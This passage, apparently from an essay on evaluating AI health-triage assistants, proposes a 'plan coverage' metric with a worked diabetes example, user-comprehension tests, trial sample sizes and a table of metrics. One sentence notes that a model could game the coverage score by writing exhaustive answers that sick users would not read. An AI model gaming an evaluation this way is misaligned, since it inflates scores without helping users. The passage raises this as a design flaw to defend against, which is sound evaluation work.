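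A developer can get more from a limited number of trials by concentrating on the messages where a failure would do the most damage. Suppose 1% of users describe a possible emergency, and the assistant has no failures in 300 independent tests of such cases. Its failure rate on them could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 100 missed emergencies per million users overall. This approach works only if testers can recognise possible emergencies from the opening message, because the tests would not cover an emergency that looks like a routine question.

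### Scoring a plan by where it sends people

Most triage tests assume that each message has one correct answer. But an incomplete message could come from several people who need different things, and a good conditional plan may send each of them to the right place. Plan coverage is the share of those people for whom the answer works:

plan coverage = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × 1 if the answer leads to the right action, 0 if not)

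To calculate this metric, experts first list the situations that fit the user's message and decide what the user should do in each. They then estimate how likely each situation is. Finally, graders read the answer as if they were in each situation, using only what the user could know, and record what it would lead them to do.

With invented probabilities, three possible answers to the person with type 1 diabetes and no working meter score as follows:

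| Situation | Probability | "Rest and ring the clinic tomorrow" | "Go to A&E if your ketones are high, otherwise rest" | "Go to A&E now, unless you've stopped vomiting and are keeping drinks down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, still vomiting | 60% | Wrong | Wrong, since they can't check | Right |
| Low blood sugar, still vomiting | 10% | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right, but they also need sugar |
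| Mild stomach bug, now keeping drinks down | 30% | Right | Right | Right |
| Plan coverage | | 30% | 30% | 90% |

The third answer gets no credit here for the person with low blood sugar. Adding "if you're shaky or sweaty, have a sugary drink first" would raise its coverage to 100%. A judge who considered only the main recommendation would mark the third answer as over-triage for the person with the stomach bug.

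Plan coverage could also be used to score answers to messages that existing tests leave out. Linzmayer and colleagues excluded 76 health conversations before physicians labelled them. Eight were in Spanish or French, and the others had too little clinical detail to support one level of urgency, including one that said only "infant crying 2 hours". Excluding them was reasonable for a test with one right answer per case. But a worried parent may well send that message, and a good first answer would distinguish a baby who settles after a feed from one who is feverish or limp.

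If the experts leave a situation off the list, an answer that is dangerous in that situation can still score 100%. Several clinicians should therefore write their lists independently before they see any answers. Language models could suggest more situations for the clinicians to check, much as the NOHARM team used them to suggest actions.

Weighting situations by probability can also hide a failure in a rare serious illness when a mild one is much more common. If 97% of the people who send a message have a harmless illness, "stay at home" has 97% coverage. Testers can apply the harm weights to each situation or report coverage of the dangerous situations separately.

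A model could also get a perfect score by writing three pages that cover everything, though a sick person probably won't read them all. Limiting length and penalizing conditions that the user can't check would help. A better test is to give the answer to ordinary people, assign each a situation, and ask what they would do. If the third answer covers 90% of situations but only two thirds of readers choose the right branch, its coverage in practice is about 60%.

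The method should also work outside medicine wherever experts can list the possibilities. If a tenant writes "I got a letter about eviction", the letter might be a first warning, a court claim or notice of a date for the bailiffs. For personal decisions, where experts often can't agree on the right action, coverage would measure little more than their opinions.

### What the user understood and did

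All the metrics so far grade the assistant's text, but the purpose of advice is to help users act correctly, so an evaluation should also measure the share of users who end up taking the right action. Suppose one assistant gives the right advice to 90% of users and 60% of them follow it, while another gives it to 80% and 80% of them follow it. If nobody acts correctly after wrong advice, 54% of the first group and 64% of the second do the right thing. A benchmark that graded only the answers would rank the first assistant higher.

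Testers can measure understanding with little effort by showing people one reply, taking it away, and asking what they would do now, what would make them change course, and where they would go. Someone who identifies the right level of care but can't name a warning sign has understood only part of the plan. This test measures only what people intend to do, and in the Portuguese study fewer than half did what they had planned.

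A randomised trial with follow-up is the most direct way to find out what people do and whether they fare better than they would have without the assistant. A trial needs about 375 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 54% and 64%. Rare disasters are much harder to study this way, because detecting a fall in severe harm from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 people per group and follow-up on nearly all of them.

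Outcomes also depend on luck. Most people who ignore chest pain will survive the night, and some who go straight to hospital will die there. A small trial should therefore measure whether people took the right action given what they could have known, and treat health outcomes as supporting evidence. Rare failures still need separate tests with many cases.

| Metric | Question it answers | Data needed |
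|---|---|---|
| Per-draw failure rate | How likely is one user's answer to be wrong? | Several sampled answers to each of many cases |
| Cost-weighted error or net benefit | Does the assistant strike an acceptable balance between missed emergencies and needless trips? | Both error rates, a realistic mix of cases and a range of weights |
| Severity-weighted harm against a baseline | Does the advice do less harm than having no assistant? | Expert ratings of actions and omissions, and what users would otherwise do |
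| Tail average and worst-group score | How bad are the worst answers, and who gets them? | Many independent cases, with groups chosen in advance |
| Rule of three | How common could a failure be if the test found none? | The number of independent trials |
| Plan coverage | Does the answer work for everyone who might have sent this message? | A list of situations, with the right action and probability for each |
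| Share of users who act correctly | Does the advice lead people to do the right thing? | A trial with a control group and follow-up |
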